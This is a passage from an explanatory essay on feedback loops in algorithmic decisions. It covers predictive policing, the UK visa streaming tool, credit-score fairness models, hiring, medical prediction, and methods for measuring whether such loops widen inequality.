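and x(1 − x) cancels when one is divided by the other. Residents' reports do not need this filter, since they do not depend on where officers went.

A police force can filter the records without changing the software. Ensign and Friedler tested this with PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated runs of one year each. Filtering made the predictions fluctuate around the right split, though they were still noisy. Without it, they varied widely between runs and did not settle at the true rates.

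The correction accounts for where officers went, but not for what they did there. If officers in A search more people per patrol, or record minor offences that officers in B ignore, the filtered records will still exaggerate crime in A. Ensign and Friedler assume that the crimes officers find follow the true crime rate, and they acknowledge that the correction may fail otherwise. The Oakland arrests suggest that this assumption can be badly wrong for drug offences.

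### What the Los Angeles trial could detect

Police in Los Angeles tested crime-prediction software in a randomised trial in three divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, and were encouraged to patrol them when they had time. Random assignment determined whether the day's map came from the software or a police analyst, and officers did not know which they had. The trial produced 249 usable days with the software's maps and 261 with the analysts'. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) later analysed who was arrested.

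The table combines the three divisions and, like the original analysis, scales up the software figures for North Hollywood because it had fewer software days.

| | Analysts' maps | Software's maps |
|---|---|---|
| All arrests | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black | 41.0% | 40.6% |
| Latino | 45.2% | 46.0% |
| White | 13.8% | 13.4% |
| Arrests inside the boxes | 169 | 326 |
| Black | 48.5% | 55.8% |
| Latino | 39.6% | 34.4% |
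| White | 11.8% | 9.8% |

Brantingham and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the ethnic mix of arrests across the divisions or inside the boxes. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on software days, but the software had also picked places with about twice as much reported crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third, Foothill.

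The evidence is much stronger for whole divisions than for the boxes. With more than 5,000 arrests in each group, a change of about three percentage points in the Black share of arrests would probably have been detectable. But only 6% of arrests on software days took place inside the boxes, so even a large change there would barely affect the division-wide share. In Southwest, the division with the most arrests in boxes, the Black share of those arrests rose from 70% to 76%, but there were so few that the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 17.

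The trial was also a poor test for a feedback loop because police in the same divisions switched between the two kinds of map from day to day. Patrols on software days could affect the records used to make later maps of both kinds, so much of any distortion would cancel out in the comparison. To detect a loop, researchers would need to use each method in separate areas for long enough to build up separate records.

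Another limitation is that the trial compared the software with analysts. If the analysts' maps already sent too many patrols to minority neighbourhoods, software that did the same would show no difference. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that the trial cannot show whether arrests were biased to begin with. It also did not measure stops or searches, although arrests make up only about 1.6% of the department's 1.5 million yearly contacts with the public. The researchers think it unlikely that these contacts rose without a rise in arrests, but they had no data to rule it out. The Markup (2021) notes that the research came from PredPol's founders, who had an interest in the result.

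The trial is compatible with the urn model. The Los Angeles software predicted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. Victims report most of these crimes, so patrols add few records and w in the urn model would be low. Brantingham and colleagues say there may be reason for pessimism if software uses arrests or crimes that police can choose whether to pursue.

Patrols may create a balancing loop for crimes such as burglary. If officers deter burglars, an area with more patrols will have fewer burglaries on record and get fewer patrols later. At average patrol times, reported crime fell by 7.4% when patrols used the software's maps and 3.5% when they used the analysts', though the estimates were too imprecise to show that the software did better. The urn model leaves out deterrence, so it is most relevant to offences that patrols uncover but do not prevent.

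Records from other cities show that the software targeted neighbourhoods unequally in practice. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) reports that PredPol directed police in Haverhill, Massachusetts, to neighbourhoods with three times the city's average Latino population and twice its low-income population. This treatment gap could come from differences in crime, differences in reporting, old police records or a feedback loop. Telling these causes apart would require a measure of crime that does not depend on police attention, like the health survey in Oakland.

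Several cities have since stopped using such tools. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* reports that Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, Santa Cruz banned predictive policing later that year, and Oakland's council voted for a ban in January 2021. It also reports that more police departments than ever were using some kind of data-driven method.

### The UK visa tool

A prediction may also change how an official judges a person. Brantingham and colleagues mention the worry that officers become more suspicious of people inside a predicted crime area. Their trial could not test this, because officers were told that the boxes on their map had the highest risk, whichever map they received.

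The UK's visa system provides more evidence of this. In 2015, the Home office, the UK's interior ministry, began to introduce a "streaming tool" that rated visa applications green, amber or red for risk. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017), a report by the independent inspector of the border and immigration system, describes the tool as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions leading to a rating. Officials made the final decisions.

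Nationality affected the rating, and people from countries on a list of "suspect" nationalities automatically got a red one. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), a nationality could join the list if it had a high number of "adverse events". These included breaches such as overstaying a visa, but also refused visa applications. That completed a possible loop:

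red ratings for a nationality → (+) visa refusals → (+) adverse events on record → (+) red ratings

The loop is reinforcing, and it could also keep a nationality on the list after the original problem has ended. In an invented example, a nationality goes on the list if it has more than 25 adverse events per 100 applications. Countries X and Y both normally have 20. One year, confusion over new paperwork raises the figure for X to 27, and X goes on the list. If red ratings lead to 8 extra refusals per 100, X will have 28 adverse events the next year, even though its applicants now have the paperwork right. X then stays on the list, with a figure 8 points higher than Y's, for as long as the rule is in force.

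This kind of loop does not require a model that learns from data, because officials only had to update the list using past decisions. It also does not require biased officials, since anyone who checks red applications more thoroughly may find genuine problems they would have missed in green ones, much as police find more crime where they patrol more.

The loop depends on red ratings causing refusals. Bolt obtained figures for visit visas at the Croydon office in January and February 2017, and the number of decisions managers expected each officer to make per day.

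| Rating | Applications | Refused | Expected decisions per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 3.6% | 75 |
| Amber | 3,662 | 18.9% | 35 |
| Red | 6,421 | 51.4% | 25 |

The refusal rates do not prove that the ratings influenced officers. If the tool was good at identifying weak applications, officers would have refused more of the red ones even without seeing the colour. Separating the two explanations requires similar applications with different ratings. The office once created some by accident, when someone temporarily deleted one question and the tool rated some normally green applications amber. Comparing their refusal rate with that of similar applications rated green could have shown how much the rating mattered.

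There are other reasons to suspect that the tool influenced officers' decisions. Bolt warned of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes, and was concerned that the tool could become "a de facto decision-making tool". When inspectors disputed some decisions, managers appeared to use the ratings to justify them. Officers also had little time for each decision. At one point, those in Istanbul averaged 137 a day, or just over three minutes each.

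The rules for checking decisions also encouraged officers to follow the rating. Bolt (2020), in *An inspection of the Home Office’s Network Consolidation Programme*, reports that officers needed a manager's approval to grant an application rated red, or to refuse one rated green if no new checks or adverse information had come up. Agreeing with the rating was therefore less work than disagreeing with it, and managers were less likely to notice mistakes that matched the rating.

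Even so, officers did not simply follow the tool. They granted nearly half of the red applications in the Croydon figures. In 2019, managers told Bolt that the grant rate for red visitor applications from Africa was 55%, and Bolt watched an officer approve two linked red applications after considering the evidence. The inspectors were confident in 2020 that a red rating did not mean automatic refusal, but they were less sure that officers assessed every green application on its merits, since officers granted 99.5% of green visitor applications from Africa. If officers were too trusting of green applications and too doubtful of red ones, both errors would have widened the gap between nationalities.

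The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court with the help of Foxglove, a legal non-profit. The charity argued that using nationality was discriminatory. It also argued that the feedback loop made the tool irrational in law, according to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020). The Home Office denied that the tool discriminated but agreed to stop using it from 7 August 2020 while redesigning the process. No court ruled on the arguments, so the case did not establish that the loop had raised refusals. How the tool weighed its factors also remained secret.

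The Home Office said it would in the meantime sort most applications by personal attributes, such as evidence of previous travel, and ignore nationality, according to Civil Service World's *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*. This removes the direct route through the list, but part of the loop could remain. People who were refused visas have had fewer chances to travel, so sorting by previous travel may still favour nationalities that had fewer refusals.

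### Do experiments on human and AI bias apply to officials?

In *How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied a similar loop through controlled experiments with 1,401 participants in total. People's biases can enter an AI system through its data, and they found that using a biased system can then make people more biased. The effect was significantly larger than when people interacted with other people, and it appeared in judgements of what participants saw, of emotions and of social matters.

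People seem to be influenced partly because they expect AI to be accurate. The Debrief reports that participants were less influenced when the researchers told them that the AI's answers came from another person. The experiments also showed that an accurate AI can improve people's judgements, so AI's influence can reduce or increase errors, depending on the quality of the system.

These results make it more plausible that red ratings affected visa officers, but they do not show how large the effect was. Visa officers had training and could look at documents such as bank statements, which gave them grounds to disagree with the tool, and the Croydon grants show that they often did. But they also had to meet daily targets and ask a manager for permission to differ from the tool, which participants in experiments do not usually have to do. Some visa staff told inspectors that they relied too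 much on the tool and were losing their skill at assessing risk.

Visa officers also faced selective labels, since they could not learn whether someone they refused would have gone home on time. An officer who wrongly trusts red ratings may refuse many honest applicants without ever seeing evidence of the mistake, so years of experience could strengthen that trust rather than correct it.

Researchers could measure the rating's effect on trained officials directly by hiding it for a random sample of applications and comparing refusal rates. If officials refused 51% of red applications when they could see the rating and 45% when they could not, the rating would account for six percentage points. The rest would reflect differences between the applications, including any that earlier refusals had caused.

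## Loops through people's lives: credit, jobs and medical care

The loops in policing and visa decisions can run even if the people behind the records stay the same. Decisions about loans, jobs and treatment also change people's lives. A loan might pay for training that leads to a better job, or it might leave the borrower with a debt they cannot repay. In both cases, the borrower's finances have changed by the time the next lender assesses them. In Pagan and colleagues' classification, this is an individual loop if the borrower's real ability to repay changes, and a feature loop if only the credit score does. Most research on these loops uses models and simulations, so the results depend on each model's assumptions about how a decision affects a person.

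### When a loan helps the borrower

Much of this research builds on a model from Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score by 75 points, and a default lowers it by 150. If p is the chance of repayment, the average change in score is

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

This is positive if p is above two-thirds. The lender has a different break-even point. If it earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, its average profit is

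p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

which is positive only if p is above 80%. Lenders tend to be the more cautious side because a default can cost them the whole sum, while a repayment earns them only the interest. People whose chance of repayment is between two-thirds and 80% would therefore benefit from a loan on average, but a lender that maximises profit refuses them. Below two-thirds, a loan is bad for both sides on average.

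The table applies these numbers to an invented group of 100 applicants. The lender starts with the safest and works down.

| Applicants | Chance of repayment | Lender's average profit per loan | Borrower's average score change | Whole group's average change if lending stops here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 | 90% | +0.5 | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| Next 20 | 75% | −0.25 | +18.8 | +14.3 |
| Next 20 | 60% | −1 | −15 | +11.3 |
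| Next 20 | 50% | −1.5 | −37.5 | +3.8 |
| Last 20 | 40% | −2 | −60 | −8.3 |

A lender that maximises profit stops after 20 loans, and the group's average score rises by 10.5 points. With 40 loans it would rise by 14.3, the most that lending can achieve here. Each loan after that reduces the gain. Above 62 loans, the group gains less than it would under the profit-maximising policy, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. Its average score ends up lower than it started if there are more than 86 loans, which they call active harm.

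Liu and colleagues prove that a profit-maximising lender never causes active harm if its break-even point is higher than the borrowers'. Such a lender can still widen the gap between groups, because a group with more safe applicants gets more of the beneficial loans.

### How a fairness rule can help or harm

One common fairness rule, demographic parity, requires the lender to approve the same share of applicants in each group. If the rule raised the group's lending rate in the table from 20% to 40%, the group would benefit. At 62% it would do no better than at 20%, and at 90% its average score would fall.

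The rate the lender chooses depends partly on the sizes of the groups. If the disadvantaged group makes up 18% of applicants, each small rise in the common rate adds 18 loans in that group for every 82 in the other. If those 18 borrowers have a 50% chance of repaying, the lender loses 27 units on them. It makes the money back if the other 82 have a better than roughly 87% chance of repaying. The lender may therefore comply by making many loans that hurt the smaller group. If the groups were the same size, the lender would stop raising the rate earlier, because a loan earns at most 1 unit, which can't offset an average loss of 1.5.

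Liu and colleagues tested the rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, in a population that was 18% Black and 82% white. When the lender lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repayment, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black applicants. When the lender lost ten times as much, it needed a repayment probability of about 91% to break even, and demographic parity did not lower their average score because the lender was too cautious to lend as widely. The score distributions and repayment rates came from real data, but the 75-point gain, the 150-point penalty and the lender's losses were assumptions.

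Another rule, equality of opportunity, requires the lender to approve the same share of the people in each group who would repay. With the fourfold loss, Black applicants' average score was about the same under this rule as under profit maximisation.

Equality of opportunity, which requires a lender to approve the same share of those who would repay in each group, can reduce lending to a disadvantaged group. Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each. In group A, 40 people have a 95% chance of repaying and 60 have a 10% chance. In group B, 60 have an 85% chance and 40 have a 70% chance. A lender that breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment approves 40 applicants in A and 60 in B. It approves 86% of those who would repay in A, but only 65% in B. The cheapest way for the lender to equalise these rates is to cut the loans in A from 40 to about 30, even though A already had fewer.

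Fairness rules do better when the lender underestimates how likely the disadvantaged group is to repay. If a bank believes applicants have a 75% chance of repaying when the true figure is 85%, it turns down loans that would benefit both sides. A rule that makes it lend more can correct the mistake.

The harmful cases depend most on the size of the penalty for default relative to the reward for repayment. If a repayment adds g points and a default removes d, the borrower's score breaks even on average when the probability of repayment is d/(g + d). Doubling the reward from 75 to 150 points would lower this break-even probability from two-thirds to one half, and halving the reward would raise it to four-fifths.

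Liu and colleagues also assume that a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged. In simulations for *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, a refusal instead lowers the score by 50 points. With the original reward and penalty, a loan is then better for the applicant's expected score than a refusal if 225p − 150 is greater than −50, which means that the probability of repayment, p, is above about 44%. By that standard, many loans that are harmful in the original model would leave applicants better off than a refusal.

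Liu and colleagues suggest targeting the outcome directly. A lender could decide how much profit it is willing to give up, then choose the lending rate that raises the disadvantaged group's average score the most within that limit. In the table, the second group of 20 loans would cost the lender 5 of its 10 units of profit. A lender that misjudges how loans affect borrowers could cause the harm it is trying to avoid, so this approach needs a good estimate of that effect.

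### What changes over many rounds

Liu and colleagues' model covers one round of lending. D'Amour and colleagues at Google extended it to many rounds, with borrowers' scores changing as they repay or default (Srinivasan, 2020, *ML-fairness-gym*). They found that a lender can meet equality of opportunity in every round and still violate it overall.

For example, suppose a lender approves 50% of the creditworthy applicants in both groups in one year and 80% in the next. Group A has 80 creditworthy applicants in the first year and 20 in the second, while group B has 20 and then 80. Over the two years, 56 of the 100 creditworthy applicants in A get loans, compared with 74 of the 100 in B. The gap arises because the number of creditworthy applicants changes differently in each group, which is likely when lending affects creditworthiness.

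Fairness can also cost a lender less if it looks further ahead. According to *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, a lender loses almost nothing by accepting applicants just below its break-even point, because those who repay come back as safer customers and the lender can refuse those who default. The study tested this on American credit data with the 75-point reward, the 150-point penalty and the 50-point loss from refusal. The cut-off for Black applicants that maximised immediate profit was a score of about 655. When the study included how the lender's decisions changed the population it later dealt with, every cut-off from there down to about 580 was a poor choice, because some lower cut-off did at least as well for both the lender and the worse-off group, and better for at least one of them.

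This result depends on the rule leaving the cut-off for white applicants unchanged. Under a different rule, which only required the groups' rejection rates to converge, the lender also raised the white cut-off, from about 600 to as high as 700, and lost more on white applicants than it gained on Black ones.

A lender that judges its policy by accuracy can also mistake harm to borrowers for progress. In an extreme version of the simulation, repayment never raised a score and default still removed 150 points. Lending to more Black applicants made them less creditworthy on average, yet the lender's decisions became more accurate, because more of these borrowers had defaulted and were now people it was right to refuse.

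Small changes to the model can reverse its conclusions about fairness rules. Williams and Kolter (2019) also studied lending over time, but used a slightly different rule for how people's circumstances change. According to Zhang (2024) in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, they found the opposite of what Liu and colleagues did: profit maximisation may increase inequality, and fairness rules can sometimes narrow the gap between the groups.

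### People who stop applying

People who are refused loans may also stop applying. In an invented example, two groups start with 1,000 applicants each, and a lender approves 80% of group A and 50% of group B every year. Half of those it refuses never apply again, and everyone else applies again each year. Group A therefore loses 10% of its applicants each year and group B loses 25%. After five years, A has 590 applicants and B has 237. Group A got 1.6 times as many loans as B at the start, and it now gets about four times as many. The approval rates have not changed, so an auditor who checked only those would miss the growing gap.

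This is a sampling loop, so the lender also gets less data about group B each year. Hashimoto and colleagues (2018) studied groups that leave a service because it works badly for them, and in Jin and colleagues' simulated platform, the entire smaller group left this way. Dankloff's *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* adds social influence, so simulated applicants may also drop out when they see the lender refusing their group more often than others.

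The lending simulator in *Simulating Eutopia* models both people dropping out and changes in their wealth. When the lender aimed for equality of opportunity, between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. When it aimed for equal wealth instead, nearly everyone received a loan, the wealth gap closed, and the lender still earned two-thirds of its maximum profit.

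But in this simulator, repaying a loan makes the borrower richer and defaulting leaves their wealth unchanged, so borrowing can't make anyone worse off. Lending to nearly everyone looks much less attractive if, as Liu and colleagues assume, a default does twice as much harm as a repayment does good.

### When no single cut-off can help

Lenders often cannot set different cut-offs for different groups, because anti-discrimination law may forbid it. Zhang, working with Anette Hosoi, asked what a single cut-off can achieve. In their model, an on-time payment raises a borrower's chance of repaying the next loan by k, and a late payment lowers it by ck. The average change for a borrower whose chance is p is

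k[p − c(1 − p)] = k[(1 + c)p − c]

If a failure lowers a person's chance of success by twice as much as a success raises it (c = 2), the break-even chance is two-thirds, as in Liu and colleagues' model. If a success adds 5 percentage points (k = 5), someone with a 90% chance gains 3.5 points on average and someone with a 75% chance gains only 1.25, so the gap between them widens.

Now suppose that, for any given chance of repayment, the share of people above it is at least as large in the advantaged group as in the disadvantaged group. Suppose also that nobody is close enough to 0% or 100% to reach those limits in the next round. A cut-off at the break-even point then gives both groups their highest possible averages, but the gap between them stays the same or grows. A higher cut-off denies people loans that would help them, and a lower one adds loans that hurt the recipients on average.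 Any shared cut-off that narrows the gap does so by holding back the advantaged group.

One corollary in the paper states too broadly that no cut-off can narrow the gap. Suppose c is 2, everyone in the advantaged group has a 50% chance of repaying, and everyone in the other group has a 30% chance. With a cut-off of 40%, only the advantaged group gets loans. These loans lower that group's average, so the gap narrows even though the other group is no better off.

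A structural intervention, in Zhang's terms, changes the consequences of a decision instead of the cut-off. For example, lenders could let struggling borrowers pause payments, or credit agencies could deduct fewer points for one late payment. Both changes lower c in the model. If c falls from 2 to 1, the break-even point drops to 50%, and a borrower with a 60% chance of repaying gains 1 point on average instead of losing 1. Loans that would have harmed such borrowers now help them, so a lower cut-off can benefit the disadvantaged group.

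Lowering c for everyone does not close the gap immediately, because the advantaged group benefits too. For borrowers at 90% and 60%, the gap grows by 3 points in the next round instead of 4.5. But over many rounds, the advantaged group runs into the 100% limit and the other group can catch up. Lowering c only for the disadvantaged group affects the gap more directly.

Zhang applied the model to mortgage applications from Massachusetts in 2021. White applicants were ahead of Black applicants at every level of predicted repayment, as the theorem requires. When c was below 1, both groups approached a 100% chance of repayment without any intervention. When c was above 1, the outcome depended on the intervention, and a large reduction in c for everyone was the best option if policymakers could afford it.

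The application data did not include repayments, so Zhang estimated the risk of a late payment from four features, using a model trained on other mortgages. The simulation also reassessed every household in each round, whereas real homeowners do not have to keep reapplying for their mortgage. People the lender refuses never improve in the simulation, so some members of both groups can stay below the cut-off permanently. In reality, they might find a better job or pay off other debts.

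### Jobs and the value of training

In the labour market, people's expectations about a decision can affect them before it is made. CCC's *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), a workshop report, points to economic research on how a community's belief that it will be treated fairly affects its members' incentives to invest in skills.

Suppose a job is worth €10,000 more than the alternative, and training for it costs €3,000. In group A, training raises the chance of getting the job from 20% to 60%, so the training is worth €4,000. Employers doubt the abilities of group B, so training raises their chance only from 10% to 30% and is worth €2,000. As a result, only people in A train. The employers' records then show that workers from B have fewer skills, which appears to justify the doubts. Hiring software trained on those records would also predict that people from B have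 fewer skills, even if the groups were equally able to begin with.

A fairness rule can break this loop if it makes training worthwhile. Liu and colleagues describe a model by Hu and Chen (2018) in which employers in a temporary labour market must hire from each group at the same rate. The rule provably leads to a fair long-term outcome in the permanent labour market, where it does not apply. It does this by changing people's prospects early in their careers. In the training example, the rule would do little if group B could not afford the training or if employers ignored the skills people gained.

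Hiring software can also start a beneficial loop. CCC cites a case in which algorithmic screening of CVs reduced discrimination against candidates with non-traditional backgrounds. If people get jobs they would otherwise have missed, they gain experience that strengthens their next application.

Public employment services must decide whom to help, and Scher and colleagues (2023) used simulations to study such targeting over time. In an invented example, an employment office has 100 places on a course and 100 job seekers in each of two groups. Without the course, 50% of group A and 40% of group B would find work within six months. The course adds 15 percentage points to anyone's chance.

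| Who gets the places | Group A finding work | Group B finding work | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| 70 people in A, 30 in B | 60.5% | 44.5% | 16 points |
| 30 people in A, 70 in B | 54.5% | 50.5% | 4 points |

The same predictions could lead an office to give more places to A if it favours people with good prospects, or to B if it favours those with poor prospects. If work experience makes the next job easier to find, the resulting gap carries over to later rounds.

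The example assumes that the course helps both groups equally. If it added only 5 points for people in B, giving them 70 places would leave a gap of 11 points, slightly more than with no course. A prediction of who will find work does not show who would benefit from help, so the office needs to estimate both.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* suggests that its lending model could also describe medical treatment. Successful treatment improves a patient's outlook, unsuccessful treatment leaves it unchanged, and going untreated lets the illness get worse. Under these assumptions, there is no break-even point below which treatment does harm, so treating more people in a disadvantaged group can only help them. But real treatments can have serious side effects, in which case there is a break-even point again.

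Doctors also have to decide what a poor prediction means. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones, and has always treated every patient.

| | Fast-growing tumours | Slow-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| One-year survival with treatment | 45% | 55% |
| One-year survival without treatment | 20% | 50% |

A model trained on the hospital's records correctly predicts that 45% of patients with fast-growing tumours and 55% of the others will survive. To spare patients a burdensome treatment that seems unlikely to save them, doctors start treating only those with a predicted chance above 50%. Patients with fast-growing tumours are no longer treated, so their survival rate falls to 20% and 25 more people die.

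The model now appears better at telling patients apart. Before the change, it had a 55% chance of ranking a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. After the change, the chance is 69%, because the patients with the worse prediction are now much more likely to die. Van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) examine this problem in *When Accurate Prediction Models Yield Harmful Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*.

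Comparing predicted with actual survival would reveal the change at first, because the model predicted 45% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But if the hospital retrains the model on the new records, the model will predict 20% and the gap will disappear. If the predictions match the survival rates for every type of patient both before and after deployment, using the model has not changed those rates, so it has not saved any lives.

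The harm comes from treating the patients with the better outlook when the others benefit more from treatment. Treatment raises the survival rate by 25 percentage points for fast-growing tumours but by only 5 for slow-growing ones. If the hospital could treat only half of its 200 patients, 95 would survive if it chose those with the worse predicted outlook, compared with 75 under the doctors' rule. If everyone received treatment, 100 would survive.

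This loop can widen inequality between social groups even if the model has no information about which group a patient belongs to. Suppose 60% of cancer patients in one group have fast-growing tumours, compared with 30% in another. If everyone gets treatment, survival is 49% in the first group and 52% in the second. Under the doctors' rule, it is 34% and 44.5%, which widens the gap from 3 percentage points to 10.5.

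### When gaps widen, persist or close

In all these cases, a decision can affect both the people who receive something and those who do not:

average change in a group = (share accepted × average effect of acceptance) + (share refused × average effect of refusal)

The gap widens if this figure is higher for the better-off group. This happens when acceptance is beneficial and that group is accepted more often or gains more each time, unless something else offsets the difference. Harmful refusals widen the gap further if they fall mainly on the worse-off group. Generous acceptance can also widen it if many of the extra loans or places harm the people who receive them.

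A gap persists if the average change is the same in both groups, or if the decision has no lasting effect on anyone. Equal treatment may not keep groups equal. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) models groups that reach parity on average but repeatedly and temporarily drift apart by chance. If one group has even a very small advantage from network effects, the separation can become permanent. An organisation that reaches parity once would therefore need to keep checking for gaps.

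Gaps close when the worse-off group gains more, for example because a rule extends loans to people who would benefit but whom a profit-maximising lender refuses. They can also close because the better-off group has reached a ceiling, as in Zhang's mortgage simulation. Lowering a cut-off is sometimes enough to close a gap. *Wealth Dynamics Over Generations* (2022) describes a society in which one group can remain stuck at a lower level of wealth than another, but admitting more people to university can let both groups end up at the same level.

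Policies that close a gap between groups can take time to work and can increase inequality in the meantime. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023) tested long-term lending policies on American credit data. The groups' chances of getting and repaying loans differed widely during the first 20 rounds but eventually became similar. If each round lasted a year, many applicants would never benefit.

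These conditions are of little use for judging a particular tool until someone estimates the effects of acceptance and refusal. *FairSense* (2025), which presents a simulation method for studying long-term fairness, takes its assumptions about lending, policing and opioid risk scores from existing studies. It describes its results as a "what-if" analysis whose validity depends on how faithfully the model represents the real setting. The most important figures a lender lacks are the effects of a loan and of a refusal on people just below its cut-off.

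## How to measure whether a loop widens inequality

A growing gap in a tool's output is weak evidence of a feedback loop. Suppose a benefits agency uses a tool to choose claimants for fraud investigations. The investigation rate is 5 percentage points higher in group B than in group A in the first year, and 12 points higher five years later. A loop could have caused the rise if investigators found errors mainly where the tool sent them and the agency retrained the tool on those errors. But the gap would also grow if a factory that employed many people from group B closed, or if the agency began to record late forms as suspected fraud. Existing inequality can also widen the gap. If group B has always been poorer and the agency extends the tool to a benefit for poor households, the gap grows even though nobody's circumstances have changed.

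Sometimes an apparent trend is an artefact of the data. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child-welfare staff in and around Pittsburgh decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. In their data, investigation rates rose by about 10 percentage points after the county introduced the tool. The county later sent the researchers a corrected dataset and advised them to exclude different cases. With those changes, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found no noticeable rise in their *Extended Analysis* of the same study.

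### Compared with what?

To measure amplification, researchers need to estimate what the gap would have been without the loop:

amplification = gap with the loop − gap under the comparison

The result depends on the comparison. Suppose the benefits agency could find out all of the following about its 12-point gap.

| Comparison | Gap under the comparison | Gap with the tool after five years | Difference |
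|---|---|---|---|
| Staff's practice before the tool | 10 points | 12 points | +2 points |
| Staff deciding today without the tool | 13 points | 12 points | −1 point |
| The same tool, never retrained | 8 points | 12 points | +4 points |

The tool is slightly better than having no tool today. It looks harmful next to the old practice because that comparison leaves out the 3 points that outside trends have since added to the gap staff would produce on their own. If the agency had never retrained the tool, the same trends would have raised its gap from 5 points to 8, and retraining added another 4. An agency that looked only at the first row might scrap the tool, which would raise the gap to 13 points, when going back to the original version would do more good.

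Only the comparison with the frozen tool isolates the effect of the feedback loop. The other two comparisons measure the tool's whole effect, including any bias it had when it was deployed. Staff working without a tool can also create a feedback loop, since they learn only from the cases they chose to examine.

Even comparing against a frozen tool may miss part of the loop, because the tool's inputs can change while its formula stays the same. If an investigation leaves a mark on a claimant's file and the formula counts such marks, the claimant's next score will be higher without any retraining. Measuring this feature loop requires a version of the tool that excludes marks left by its own earlier decisions.

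### What accuracy tests miss

Selective labels make all of these comparisons harder. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where a judge must release a defendant before anyone can observe whether the defendant returns to court.

Suppose there are 100 defendants in each of two groups. Judges release 80 from group A, of whom 72 return, and 40 from group B, of whom 36 return. A tool that gave every released defendant a 90% chance of returning would be right on average in both groups. That result doesn't depend on what the 60 people detained from group B would have done if released. If all of them had returned, group B's true return rate would be 96%, and if none had, it would be 36%. Group A's true rate could be anywhere from 72% to 92%. The records therefore cannot show which group has the higher true rate, even if every entry is correct.

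A loop can make this worse, as in the bank's lending, because detaining more people from group B leaves fewer outcomes that could reveal a mistake.

A common remedy is to give extra weight to the released defendants who most resemble the detained ones. This fails if judges always detain a certain type of defendant, because none of the released defendants are of that type. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew.

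Sometimes the missing outcomes become available later. Laqueur tested a parole algorithm partly on people who were denied parole but left prison when their sentences expired. This is a useful check, though those people were older by then and may have behaved differently than they would have on parole.

In child welfare, a decision can also change the outcome. The Allegheny tool predicts whether a court will remove a child from home within two years, and an investigation is one of the steps that can lead to removal. Cheng and colleagues assume that if staff decide not to investigate, children are less likely to be removed and more likely to be reported again. They therefore consider their estimates of how accurate the tool would have been on its own to be imperfect. The estimates also changed when the data were corrected. In the original data, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children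 and staff using it for 46.5%. In the corrected data, staff using the tool did better, at 50.4% against 48.4% for the tool alone.

### Ways to isolate the loop

The most direct method is to handle some randomly chosen cases without regard to the score. A lender could approve a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. If 75 out of 100 repaid, the true repayment rate for refused applicants would probably be between about 66% and 84%. A lender that breaks even at 80% would still not know whether lending to this group would lose money. If 750 out of 1,000 repaid, the range would narrow to about 72% to 78%, and the lender could conclude that it would.

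Random approvals are unacceptable for some decisions, such as whether to investigate a report of serious abuse. Hiding the score from staff in random cases, as the Home Office could have done with its visa ratings, measures how much the score influences them, but not what would have happened to the people they did not investigate.

People also need to stay in the same experimental group, because many loops work through repeated contact. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomly assigned families in a Colorado county to have their scores shown or hidden, and kept each family in the same group if someone reported them again. An earlier trial of a similar tool assigned teams of staff day by day, so a family's score could be hidden for one report and shown for the next, which made the groups harder to compare.

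If the loop runs through a model that everyone shares, hiding scores for some families is not enough. As in the Los Angeles policing trial, the loop could reach both groups, so researchers have to compare whole offices. An agency might introduce the tool in 20 offices in random order and calculate

effect of the tool = change in the gap at offices with it − change at offices still waiting

If the gap grows from 5 points to 9 with the tool and from 5 to 7 without it, the tool has added 2 points. Each office needs its own records and its own version of the model, and the last offices to get the tool must wait long enough for a loop to develop. That may take years, but agencies usually want to finish introducing a tool within months.

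Differences in how offices respond to a tool can also widen a gap without a feedback loop. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) cites a study of bail in Kentucky, where a risk assessment tool benefited white defendants more than Black defendants. After the tool was introduced, leniency increased more among judges in mostly white rural counties than among judges in racially mixed urban counties. Within the same county, Black and white defendants saw similar increases in release. The gap came from the judges' different responses, which an audit of the tool's scores would not have found.

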